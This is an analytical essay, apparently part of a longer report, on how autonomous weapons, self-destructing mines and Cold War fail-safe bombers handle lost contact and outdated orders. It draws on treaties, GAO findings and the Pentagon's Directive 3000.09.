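| Continue to a target that a person chose | Small | Someone may arrive in the last seconds, or the lock may jump |
| Continue searching | Smallest | Increases with the time and area allowed, and nobody checks the target |
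| Hold and wait for the link | Uses fuel or battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down | Low while it circles, but it may fall on people below if hit |
| Return | Loses the attack and may reveal the launch site | Moves the danger to people along the way and near the launch site |
| Land | Loses the attack, and the enemy may capture the munition | Leaves explosives where civilians may find them |
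| Self-destruct | Loses the munition | Blast and debris may hit people below |

Designers can combine these responses. A munition might first hold, then fly to a disposal area and destroy itself there if the link has not returned. How long it should hold depends on how long interruptions last. Suppose they last five minutes on average and are equally likely to end in any minute, however long they have already lasted. Contact will then return within ten minutes 86% of the time. Waiting that long uses a third of the Kargu-2's endurance but only 2% of a nine-hour flight. If the jammer is protecting one place and never switches off, the munition should fly back to where it last had a signal instead of circling in the jammed area.

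Many small munitions can't safely return after losing their link because they are not built to land, and the crew may not want an armed one coming back. Returning also requires navigation, and an enemy who is jamming the control link may be jamming satellite navigation too. Self-destruction avoids leaving a live warhead for a child to find, but it can create a bad incentive before the link fails. A reader commenting on Bode and Watts's summary of their study suggested that operators who expect to lose an expensive munition anyway may settle for a doubtful or unlawful target.

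Armies have a serious military objection to aborting whenever the link is lost. A cheap transmitter would then protect whatever stands near it, giving the enemy every reason to buy more transmitters. If jamming broke the link in 60% of flights, for example, only four in ten munitions would complete their attacks, and each completed attack would cost two and a half times as much. Manufacturers sell autonomy as the remedy. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said that more autonomy would minimise the effect of electronic countermeasures on the company's munitions.

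A limited permission to continue would recover part of that loss. If half of the broken links fail after an operator has marked a target, and the rules let the munition finish those attacks, the number completed rises from four to seven out of ten. The rules could require an unbroken lock and end the permission after one minute, when the chance of new arrivals on farmland would still be only 0.3%. They could also forbid continuation in towns, where new arrivals are more likely within a minute.

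The other three munitions would still fail, and armies will argue hardest over those. An enemy who learns the rule can place stronger jammers further forward and break the link before anyone marks a target. Commanders would then want to allow searching as well, and under constant jamming a rule written for emergencies would apply to most flights. Bode and Watts would keep live human assessment of each strike, which rules out searching after the link is lost.

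Planners may be able to penalise jamming without allowing a general search for targets. A jammer has to transmit, so a munition with a suitable radio seeker could be allowed to attack only the transmitter blocking its link, within a small area and for a few minutes. Golden Horde's bombs carried seekers that could find GPS jammers. This limited permission would remove much of the benefit of jamming, and the attack would stop if the transmission stopped. But a jammer on the roof of a block of flats would also be a permitted target, so planners would still have to exclude populated areas, using information recent enough to show where people are.

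## Mines that must disarm themselves after a set time

A mine needs no fuel or radio link, so it can stay active for years after the reason for laying it has gone. Partly because of this, the oldest legal time limits on weapons that wait for their targets are those on mines. There are also decades of evidence on whether the timers work.

### One hour at sea

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its text, which the US State Department has published, bans states from laying unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The convention also covers anchored mines and torpedoes, and the event that triggers the requirement to become harmless is different for each weapon.

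| Weapon | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored mine | The person who laid it stops controlling it | One hour |
| Anchored mine | It breaks loose from its mooring | None |
| Torpedo | It misses its target | None |

An unanchored mine in a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles in an hour and 336 in a week, far from any water checked by the crew that laid it. An anchored mine stays in place until its cable breaks, so sailors can mark its position on a chart.

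None of these time limits adjusts when shipping changes. If a ferry company opens a route through an anchored minefield, the mines stay live as long as their cables hold. In that case, under the convention, states need only do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a "limited time", with no length specified.

The convention applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. A law article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced customary law. Its expiry rule is also partly out of date, because it covers only contact mines and not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound.

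### Thirty days on land

The rules for land mines are more precise. Amended Protocol II to the UN convention on conventional weapons, which states adopted in 1996, covers mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Crews who scatter mines this way cannot choose where each one lands, and nobody is there to fence off the area.

The protocol's technical annex requires anti-personnel mines of this kind to be designed so that at most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, usually through a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

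If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days. In that worst case, the back-up must disable 990 of the 1,000 mines that failed to destroy themselves. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), adds that whichever government controls the territory is responsible for clearing the mines.

The benefit of timers can be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. Over ten years, 10,000 mines without timers add up to 36.5 million mine-days if nobody clears them or sets them off. The same number of mines that only just meet the protocol's limits add up to at most 425,300, or about 1% as many. But 300,000 of those fall in the first 30 days, when the protocol allows every mine to stay live.

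The 30 days start when the mine lands, no matter how old the information behind the decision to drop it was. The protocol is also less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines of the newer kind, scattered by aircraft and artillery, in the 1991 Gulf War, though many of the records are lost, incomplete or contradictory. It was their largest combat use of these mines. Most can be set to explode after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine fails to explode, its battery should run down within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports that the Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%. That rate would leave about 12 failures among all the mines used, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported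 1,977.

| Figure | What it describes | Share that fail to self-destruct | Duds among 118,000 mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's reliability rate | Proving-ground tests | 0.01% | 12 |
| Army field manual (1998) | What soldiers should expect | 2–5% | 2,360–5,900 |
| Protocol's 30-day limit | The most the design may allow | 10% | 11,800 |
| Contractor's count | Mines found in one sector | At least 1.7% | 1,977 |

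The contractor's count is much closer to the figure in the Army's manual than to the Pentagon's rate. It would also fall within the limit that states agreed five years after the war, which shows how loose that limit is.

Part of the contractor's count is doubtful, because it listed 746 RAAM artillery-fired anti-tank mines although the Pentagon recorded firing only 432. Leaving out all 746 still gives 1,231 duds, a failure rate about a hundred times the Pentagon's. The Department of Defense objected that GAO had relied on assertions and speculation, but supplied no count of its own. The department's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought it thorough. Pentagon experts suggested that crews might have misused the mines, that the true failure rate might be higher, or that American forces had used thousands more mines than they recorded.

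Some duds never armed, so they would not explode under a vehicle or a foot. The dud count is therefore better evidence about self-destruction than about self-deactivation. The contractor's staff still treated the mines as dangerous. Some reported seeing mines explode without an obvious cause more than a year after the war. They took these to be Gators, which are scattered by aircraft, and suspected that the desert heat had set them off. A flat battery disables a mine's fuse but leaves the explosive in place.

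### Proving grounds and real ground

The Pentagon's figures came from tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines behind. In 2020 the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance of a mine remaining active after its set period at 6 in a million. That many tests cannot establish a rate so low, because even a true rate of 45 in a million would produce no failures about 5% of the time.

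Proving grounds also don't reproduce the places where armies scatter mines. GAO cites field manuals that warn that mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. During the Gulf War, blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface and uncovered others.

Later tests had worse results. An Army study in 2000 found dud rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short timers and above 10% for those with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, though testers classed only one of the 66 as a hazardous dud and found that 24 had never armed. One Gator anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it, as a child might.

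Even a timer that works perfectly is of little use to commanders moving troops into the area if they do not know when it started. An Army review found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that American ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. Another Pentagon document described the mines' locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain" and pass on.

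The bomb disposal procedure for Gator duds adds a margin to the longest timer setting. Teams wait 22 days, about one and a half times that setting, and then normally blow the mines up from a distance.

### Why most states banned timed mines too

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The ban has no exception for mines with timers. The preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes anti-personnel mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and obstructing development and the return of refugees for years.

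A reliable timer would prevent much of the harm that mines cause years after they are laid, but it would not help a mine tell a farmer from a soldier. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, objects that mines cannot make that distinction and do not respond to ceasefires. If an army scatters mines with a 15-day timer on the eve of a ceasefire, they can still kill people during its first two weeks.

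An exception for mines with timers would also be hard to police. A state that found a rival's mines would have to work out whether they had timers and how often the timers failed. GAO later tried to do this for American mines and ended up in a dispute with the Pentagon. Under a complete ban, finding a newly laid mine is enough to show a violation. Timers also do little to help deminers, who have to treat every mine they find as live.

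Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a timed mine with. The Pentagon usually compares it with a mine that has no timer, and by that comparison the timer removes about 99% of the mine-days in the example above. Governments that wanted to end the use of anti-personnel mines compared it with no mine at all, which makes every mine-day an added danger.

### The military case and the return of mines

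Armies want mines mainly to control where an enemy can move. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Pentagon argued that mines protect defenders from being outflanked and push attackers into areas where other weapons can hit them, while requiring fewer troops and less ammunition (Department of War, 2025). A timer that disarms the mines makes them more useful to the army that lays them, since its own soldiers may need to cross the same ground a week later. GAO found that some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines for fear of trapping or killing their own troops.

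This argument has gained support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025. Finland followed, and then Poland on 20 February 2026. The treaty had 166 members before they left. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine has declared its obligations suspended, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch (2025) found growing signs that Ukrainian forces are using anti-personnel mines, and that Ukraine is making some for drones to lay.

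The United States never joined the treaty, and its policy has changed from one president to the next. The December 2025 memo removed the Biden administration's limits, including the general ban on using anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Regional commanders may now authorise mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. All activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. These rules apply until the secretary signs a new policy.

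Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The figure includes victims of old mines and unexploded shells, so it does not measure how well modern timers work.

### Arriving before the timer runs out

In March 2026, photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran, showed what four munitions experts identified as American Gator anti-tank mines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reports that the mines lay about three miles from a missile site and may have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers. An Iranian state news agency reported at least one death. The US military declined to comment. The Ottawa treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and the Gator's timer settings are the same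 as in 1991, according to the defence news site TWZ.

A self-destruct timer did not protect anyone who came across one of these mines in the first hours, and it could also have endangered people. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that such a mine might explode beside someone who did not know it was there. Self-deactivation avoids that danger but leaves explosives behind.

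The farmland model from the first section shows how little a timer protects people who arrive before it expires. A mine can explode at any time until then, so the risk depends on whether anyone arrives during that period. With an arrival rate a, the chance of at least one arrival by time t is 1 − e^(−at), which keeps rising towards 100%, whereas the chance that someone is present at a given moment levels off at 17%. The table uses the farmland's invented rate and adds an invented hillside that someone visits once every ten days on average.

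| Timer setting | Chance that someone enters the farmland | Chance that someone enters the hillside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 55% | 2% |
| 48 hours | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 15 days | Almost 100% | 78% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures are not casualty rates, because many visitors would cross without setting off a mine. They show that the same timer can give ample protection in one place and almost none in another. Fences and warnings can lower the risk further, because a minefield stays where it is. An average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, an area that people can mark and avoid if the army tells them about it.

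These precautions are not possible with a moving weapon. A loitering munition with a range of only 5 km can reach an area about 600 times the size of that minefield, and nobody can fence off an area that large. A 30-day limit would never affect a munition that runs out of fuel after nine hours. On a street where someone arrives once a minute on average, the chance that someone new has arrived passes 5% after about three seconds. Diplomats who propose self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms for autonomous weapons would therefore need to set far shorter limits than the protocol does.

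The Department of War also wants to explore area-denial weapons that commanders can switch on when a threat is near and off when it has passed. These would suit a changing battlefield better than weapons with a fixed timer, but they would again depend on a link that can be lost. Jamming would leave a weapon live if it stays on until ordered off, whereas a weapon that needs a continuous signal to stay on would shut down and let the enemy drive through.

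## Nuclear bombers that turned back unless ordered on

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force adopted a rule that nuclear bombers launched on warning of an attack would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to continue. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the bombers, wanted them in the air at the first sign of a Soviet attack because they were easy to destroy on the ground, but many radar warnings were false. The Air Force called the rule "fail safe" and later "positive control".

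### Launching on a doubtful warning

The reasoning came largely from RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) calculated that, with the radar network then planned, bombs would fall on SAC's bases an average of 45 minutes after Soviet bombers crossed the radar boundary. SAC began to react only after the air defence command declared an alert. These alerts disrupted civilian life so much that commanders could declare them only on clear evidence, which a well-planned attack would probably not provide before the bombs fell.

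RAND proposed matching each step of the response to the strength of the evidence. SAC could prepare crews or send up bombers on a weak warning because it could undo both, but it should not fire ballistic missiles on such a warning because it could not call them back. Takeoff was reversible only if the bombers would return without being told to. Without this fail-safe procedure, RAND warned, the decision to launch "comes close to being a final decision".

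Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst who had worked on the vulnerability of bomber bases since the early 1950s, made the argument publicly in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He compared the rule with its opposite, in which bombers would continue unless recalled. The table shows what would happen under each rule if 100 bombers took off and five had radio trouble.

| Rule | False alarm | Real attack |
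|---|---|---|
| Return unless ordered on | All 100 return | 95 continue and five return |
| Continue unless recalled | 95 return and five fly on to attack | All 100 continue |

Wohlstetter thought that perhaps the worst way for a war to begin would be for a handful of bombers to miss a recall. With hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, such an accident would be almost certain. If each bomber had a 5% chance of missing the recall, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 would fly on in a single false alarm. Even with a failure rate of one in 1,000, that chance would be about 10% per alarm and 86% over 20 alarms.

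SAC could also have kept the bombers on the ground until the evidence was certain. Wohlstetter objected that this would leave them more vulnerable and so make an attack more likely. Because the bombers turned back by default, commanders could launch them early and put off the decision to attack.

### From the alert to the order

SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off, according to a history from Air Force Global Strike Command. In the State Department's declassified *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958), the head of the Air Force told the other service chiefs that, since 1 March, SAC's commander had had orders to launch this alert force automatically in a defence emergency, under the fail-safe rule.

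Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, published that April, described the procedure:

1. Radar detects objects that nobody can identify, and SAC declares an alert.
2. SAC's commander or a deputy, in an underground post near Omaha, orders one of scores of prepared war plans, and the alert crews take off.
3. Each crew flies towards its target as far as a fail-safe point, which varies with the mission.
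4. A crew that has no coded order to proceed by then turns round and flies home.
5. A crew that does receive the order checks it with its base, checks the message and radio frequency in case an enemy sent it, and needs a further confirming order before it can go on.

A bomber turned back at the fail-safe point if it received no final order to attack, whether because none was sent, the signal was jammed or its radio was broken. Normally only the president could give that order, though a group of senior officials could do so if the president was unable to act.

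The rule also made the attack depend on newer information than the launch did. People on the ground kept watching the radar while the bombers flew towards the fail-safe point, and Time expected them to recognise a false alarm long before the crews got there. An order to continue would reflect what they had learned since take-off. In the farmland example, the munition keeps using the morning's information because its instructions don't require a newer order.

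Past the fail-safe point, however, the default was to continue. Time reported that SAC could recall a bomber at any moment until it dropped its bombs, but a crew that lost its radio after receiving the order to attack would presumably have carried on. If the president had called off the attack an hour later, that crew would have been acting on an outdated order.

### Faults and doubts

General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the procedure foolproof, and the chief of staff's memorandum stated that SAC could launch the bombers "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. That was an overstatement, because an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon can crash on its way home. Wohlstetter pointed to accidents with B-47 bombers that year in Morocco and South Carolina and expected more as the forces became readier. A rule that makes launching seem harmless may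 also encourage commanders to launch more often.

The opposite danger was that crews would miss a genuine order. The memorandum reported that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in tests, and that the Air Force expected to get close to 100%. Wohlstetter reasoned that some radio failures in a real attack would only slightly reduce the force. This is true if the radios fail independently, but if the enemy jammed a shared frequency or destroyed the headquarters before it sent the order, most of the force might turn back together. Peacetime tests could not show how likely that was. RAND had therefore recommended strengthening SAC's communications as well as its fail-safe procedure.

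Each extra check made crews less likely to act on a false order, but also made a genuine order more likely to fail. If a crew needed three separate messages and each had a 95% chance of arriving, only 86% of crews would receive all three.

Turning back by default also does not protect against a false order that passes the checks. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a technical fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. Burdick and Wheeler wrote that the laws of probability made such an accident eventually certain. Their reasoning resembles Wohlstetter's argument against having bombers continue unless recalled, but it does little to show how soon an accident would happen. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of an accident over 50 years would be 39%, and engineers could lower the risk in the meantime.

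A false alarm in late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, tested the early stages of the response. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reported that SAC headquarters received signals of a possible attack and that bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs rushed to runways around the world. The alert lasted four minutes and exposed a flaw in communications between SAC and the air defence command. No bomber took off, so the incident shows that SAC could halt the response on the ground, but it did not test whether crews would turn back in the air.

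### The Soviet complaint of 1958

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to meet urgently about flights by nuclear-armed American aircraft towards Soviet borders. Wohlstetter wrote that the complaint exploited an inaccurate United Press report, which suggested that large numbers of Strategic Air Command bombers set off towards Russia whenever ghost signals appeared on radar. The United States replied that its bombers had made such flights only in planned exercises, and explained the fail-safe precaution.

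Time reported that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point because of an unidentified radar signal, but that SAC constantly scrambled crews on both real and test alerts. It also reported that during the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States had deliberately put alert crews in the air where Soviet radar would detect them. The Soviet charge was therefore wrong about mass flights towards Russia on false alarms, but the concern about bombers being used as military pressure had some basis.

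The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records President Eisenhower's "real distress" that press releases on the subject, apparently approved by the Defense Department, had led to the protest. Christian Herter, the State Department official at the meeting, later sent the White House evidence that the fail-safe concept had been public since November 1957.

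At the Council's meeting on 21 April, the Soviet delegation proposed that the Council call on the United States to stop the flights, but withdrew the proposal the same day, according to the United Nations' *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1958). A week later, the United States proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack, and the Soviet Union reintroduced its own text with a call for an early summit.

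The Council voted on both proposals on 2 May. The United Nations' *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records ten votes for the American proposal and a Soviet veto. The Soviet proposal lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative, said the complaint looked like an attempt to keep the bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". The Soviet representative, Arkady Sobolev, called the inspection proposal propaganda and said only an end to the flights could prevent a spontaneous nuclear war.

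Neither proposal dealt with the main difficulty that Soviet radar could show bombers approaching but not their instructions to turn back. Wohlstetter similarly criticized aerial inspection because it could not reveal where a fail-safe flight would finally go. Under the rule, a bomber that missed a message would not continue to its target, but a frightened Soviet commander could still react to its approach.

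### Weighing the two errors

When contact fails, a weapon can make two errors: attack although the order should have lapsed, or abort although the order still held. Let W be the cost of a wrongful attack, M the cost of a missed one, and q the chance that the attack is still right. The expected cost of continuing is then (1 − q)W and the expected cost of aborting is qM. Aborting is better whenever

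q < W/(W + M).

The costs in this table are invented. The 84% for the second case comes from the farmland model, under the assumption that only the arrival of civilians could make the attack wrong.

| Case when contact fails | q | W | M | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of aborting | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bomber, launched on a doubtful warning | 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 90,000 | 10 | Abort |
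| Munition searching farmland, three hours after the last look | 84% | 100 | 10 | 16 | 8.4 | Abort |
| Munition seconds from a vehicle that its operator marked | 99% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | Continue |

The bomber does better to abort unless the attack is more than 99.9% likely to be right. A wrongful attack could start a nuclear war, while in a real war the other bombers would probably make up for one that turned back.

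For the munition, continuing is the better default while the chance that the area is still empty is at least 91%. In the farmland model, that chance falls below 91% about 39 minutes after the last look, so the better default changes to aborting during the flight. This gives a validity period of 39 minutes. If the commander doubles the weight given to a wrongful attack, to 200, the period shrinks to 17 minutes. To set these weights, someone has to decide how many missed trucks are as bad as killing one family.

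Losing contact is evidence of a real attack, because an enemy is more likely to jam radios in a real war than during a false alarm. If 10% of warnings are real, and a bomber misses its messages in 5% of false alarms but 50% of real attacks, then a crew that hears nothing would be facing a real attack 53% of the time. Turning back would still be the much better choice for a single bomber.

But if jamming turned back the whole force, a missed attack would be far worse. A commander who considered it as bad as an accidental war would have a threshold of 50%, and continuing would become slightly better than turning back. The case for turning back by default therefore depended on radio failures affecting only a few bombers at a time. An army that relies on many munitions sharing one link has the same weakness, though far less is at stake.

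### Why a loitering munition is different

A bomber's crew could try another frequency, question a garbled message or notice that an instrument had failed. Their judgement had limits, because they set off without knowing whether the alert was a test or a real attack, and Wohlstetter also listed erratic individuals among the causes of accidental war. But the procedure could rely on people to carry out the checks. In an uncrewed munition, software has to carry them out, and a fault like the one in Golden Horde's first flight could stop the munition from acting on the result.

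A bomber could also land, refuel and fly again, so the main losses from turning back after a false alarm were fuel and time. Many munitions are lost if they abort, so armies are more tempted to let them continue.

The greatest difference is in the number of decisions. A crew reached its fail-safe point once, but a munition searching for three hours might find a target at any minute. SAC came closer to this with an exercise called Head Start, which kept armed B-52s in the air continuously from September to December 1958. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different message would have committed them to combat. Regular messages help a crew tell whether headquarters has sent no order or the radio has failed. But the crews were still waiting for one order to attack, and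 were not choosing targets as they circled.

A munition would need a series of fail-safe points in time, with a fresh order at each one. If it needed an order every ten minutes for three hours and each had a 95% chance of arriving, only 40% of munitions would receive all 18. If permission lapsed only after two missed orders in a row, about 96% would keep permission for the full three hours, but a munition could then search for up to 20 minutes after its last order instead of ten. These figures assume that each message fails independently. A jammer that blocks one order will probably block the next, so the second rule would give the munition ten more minutes to search without restoring contact.

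## The United States directive on ending an engagement when its limits no longer hold

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, lets a weapon continue without a new order while it stays within its limits, and requires it to stop or consult an operator when it can't. This is less strict than the rule for Strategic Air Command's bombers, which needed a new order before they could attack. The directive's first version also had a separate rule for drones that lose contact.

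### Which version applies

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, made administrative changes in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late September, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) cited a Washington Post report that the government had not yet published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one.

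Congress may also shape the update. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to revise the directive but would give it more discretion than the Senate's version. In July it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

### Two wordings of one clause

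The clause on ending an engagement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covers only time. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else stop or ask for human input. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds limits on area and other matters. The table compares the parts of the two texts relevant to outdated constraints.

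| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits named in the clause | Time frame | Time frame, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons do this | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
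| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lose contact | Must not select new targets themselves | No separate rule |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | Not on the senior reviewers' list | On the list |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most when the link is down. Under the 2012 wording, an engineer could argue that a munition complied by transmitting a request, even if nobody answered. The 2023 wording requires an answer, so a munition that has broken a limit and cannot reach anyone has to end the engagement.

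"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but a more credible one, since no series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave. The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, but it requires tests against an enemy who uses realistic countermeasures, which should include jamming if the weapon has a radio link.

The clause can work only if the weapon can measure the limit. A time limit is easy to measure. If a munition's permission ends at 12:30 and it would need 15 seconds to reach a truck it finds at 12:29:50, the software can calculate that it has too little time and break off. An area limit is harder to measure because an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. If false signals shift the munition's estimated position by a kilometre, it can cross the boundary without its software detecting the breach.

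Nor does the clause specify whether a weapon that has ended an engagement should return, circle or destroy itself.

### Targets chosen before contact was lost

The 2012 lost-communications rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon on an uncrewed craft could still strike a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it had to be designed not to select and engage any others.

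An operator can choose a group as well as a single target. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, because the software could then pick any tank of that model it came across.

The earlier choice matters because a person has already judged that particular object. The software only has to find it again, which is usually easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar truck is military. Conditions around the target can still change, but that is a smaller area than the whole zone in which a munition that searches for its own targets may strike.

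However, the 2012 rule did not limit how long before a strike the operator could select the target. Suppose an operator selects eight tanks at a crossroads at 08:00, and the drone loses contact five minutes later. The rule would still have allowed the drone to strike them at 11:00, after they had parked in a village street.

The rule's removal in 2023 had a limited effect. The 2012 text already let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the rule. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to start its own search after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs senior approval.

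The removed instruction was an engineering requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The newer test depends on what the designers intended, and a jammed drone that began searching because of a fault would not be in an intended mode. The directive covers faults under its general requirement to minimise failures, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failures.

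A restriction's effect also depends on whether it is in doctrine or in the weapon's software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Bode and Watts found signs of the same latent ability in loitering munitions. Soldiers can follow doctrine while they have a link to the weapon, but once the link fails, only a restriction in the software still has any effect.

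The directive's classification of homing missiles also depends on how recent the targeting information is. A missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that its seeker will find only the targets they selected when it switches on. As with the anti-ship Tomahawk, that chance falls quickly as the sighting of the target ages. The definition sets no minimum chance, so it is unclear how old the sighting would have to be before the missile counted as autonomous.

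### The farmland mission under the directive

The officers in the three-hour mission gave the munition a description and let it search instead of choosing a particular truck, so it is an autonomous weapon under the directive. Three senior officials would have to approve the design before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2012 rule on lost communications would not have covered this munition. If the munition had been semi-autonomous, the rule would have prevented the strike at 11:45, because nobody had selected a truck before the link failed. It seems odd that the more autonomous weapon had no equivalent rule for a lost link. The senior reviewers could demand one, but neither version of the directive requires them to.

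The remaining clause is the one on ending an engagement. At 11:45 the munition has 45 minutes left, it is inside its boundary and outside every safety circle on the no-strike list, and the truck matches the description. A family has been back at one of the farms since 10:30, but no constraint covers them, so the munition detects no breach.

| Event | Written limit broken? | Effect of the clause |
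|---|---|---|
| The munition finds no truck by 12:30 | Yes | It must stop, because it cannot obtain input |
| Wind carries it over the boundary | Yes | It must stop, if its navigation detects the crossing |
| A family returns to a farm at 10:30 | No | None |
| A friendly company enters the farmland at 11:00 | No | None |
| A ceasefire takes effect at 11:00 | No | None |

The clause stops a weapon that violates a valid constraint, but not one that stays within a constraint that is out of date, as the munition does in the last three rows of the table.

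The clause uses the officers' intentions as the standard for the time frame, area and other constraints, and the munition has kept to all of these. One could argue that the strike was still inconsistent with their intentions, because they never intended to endanger a family. But even on this broader reading, the munition's software has access only to what the officers wrote by 08:50, not to what they would want at 11:45.

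Other parts of the directive do cover the harm. It defines an "unintended engagement" to include unacceptable collateral damage, and it counts "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Designers must reduce the probability of such failures, and senior reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. These requirements might lead a company to fit a sensor that detects people. But they apply during design and testing, months or years before anyone learns which farm the family will return to.

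The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". It therefore allows some risk of a wrong strike for the sake of the mission, and a designer could cite it to argue against a munition that aborts whenever there is any doubt.

Commanders can make the clause cover more situations by writing their assumptions as constraints. The officers assumed that the farmland was empty. If they had prohibited strikes with people within 100 metres, and the munition carried a heat camera, the family's presence would be a breach whenever the camera could see them. A camera cannot detect a ceasefire, but commanders can account for one indirectly by setting a validity period.

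Suppose the officers had written that permission lapses 30 minutes after the latest photograph of the farmland, and that the munition had received one, taken by a second drone at 09:45, just before the link failed. Permission would have lapsed at 10:15, 15 minutes before the family came back. The clause would then have required the munition to end the engagement, because no operator could respond. The army would have lost its chance to hit the truck, and probably the munition as well.

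### What the directive leaves to commanders

The directive sets no maximum time frame. It also does not apply to mines, for which the Pentagon has a fixed limit of 30 days. Leaving out a single number is reasonable, because a limit that suited a ship's gun firing at missiles for a few seconds would be useless for a drone searching for trucks. But the commander still needs a way to choose a time frame, which the directive does not provide.

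The clause also doesn't specify when the time frame starts, so it could be counted from launch, activation or the last look. Nor does it set conditions for renewal. An operator could extend the time frame by an hour after studying new images, or by sending a routine message without any new check.

The 2023 glossary does not define "engagement", which adds to the uncertainty. If an engagement includes the whole search, a time frame limits how long the munition may search. If it begins when the sensors match a truck, the time frame might restrict only the final dive. A staff that wants to limit the search should therefore write a separate limit for it.

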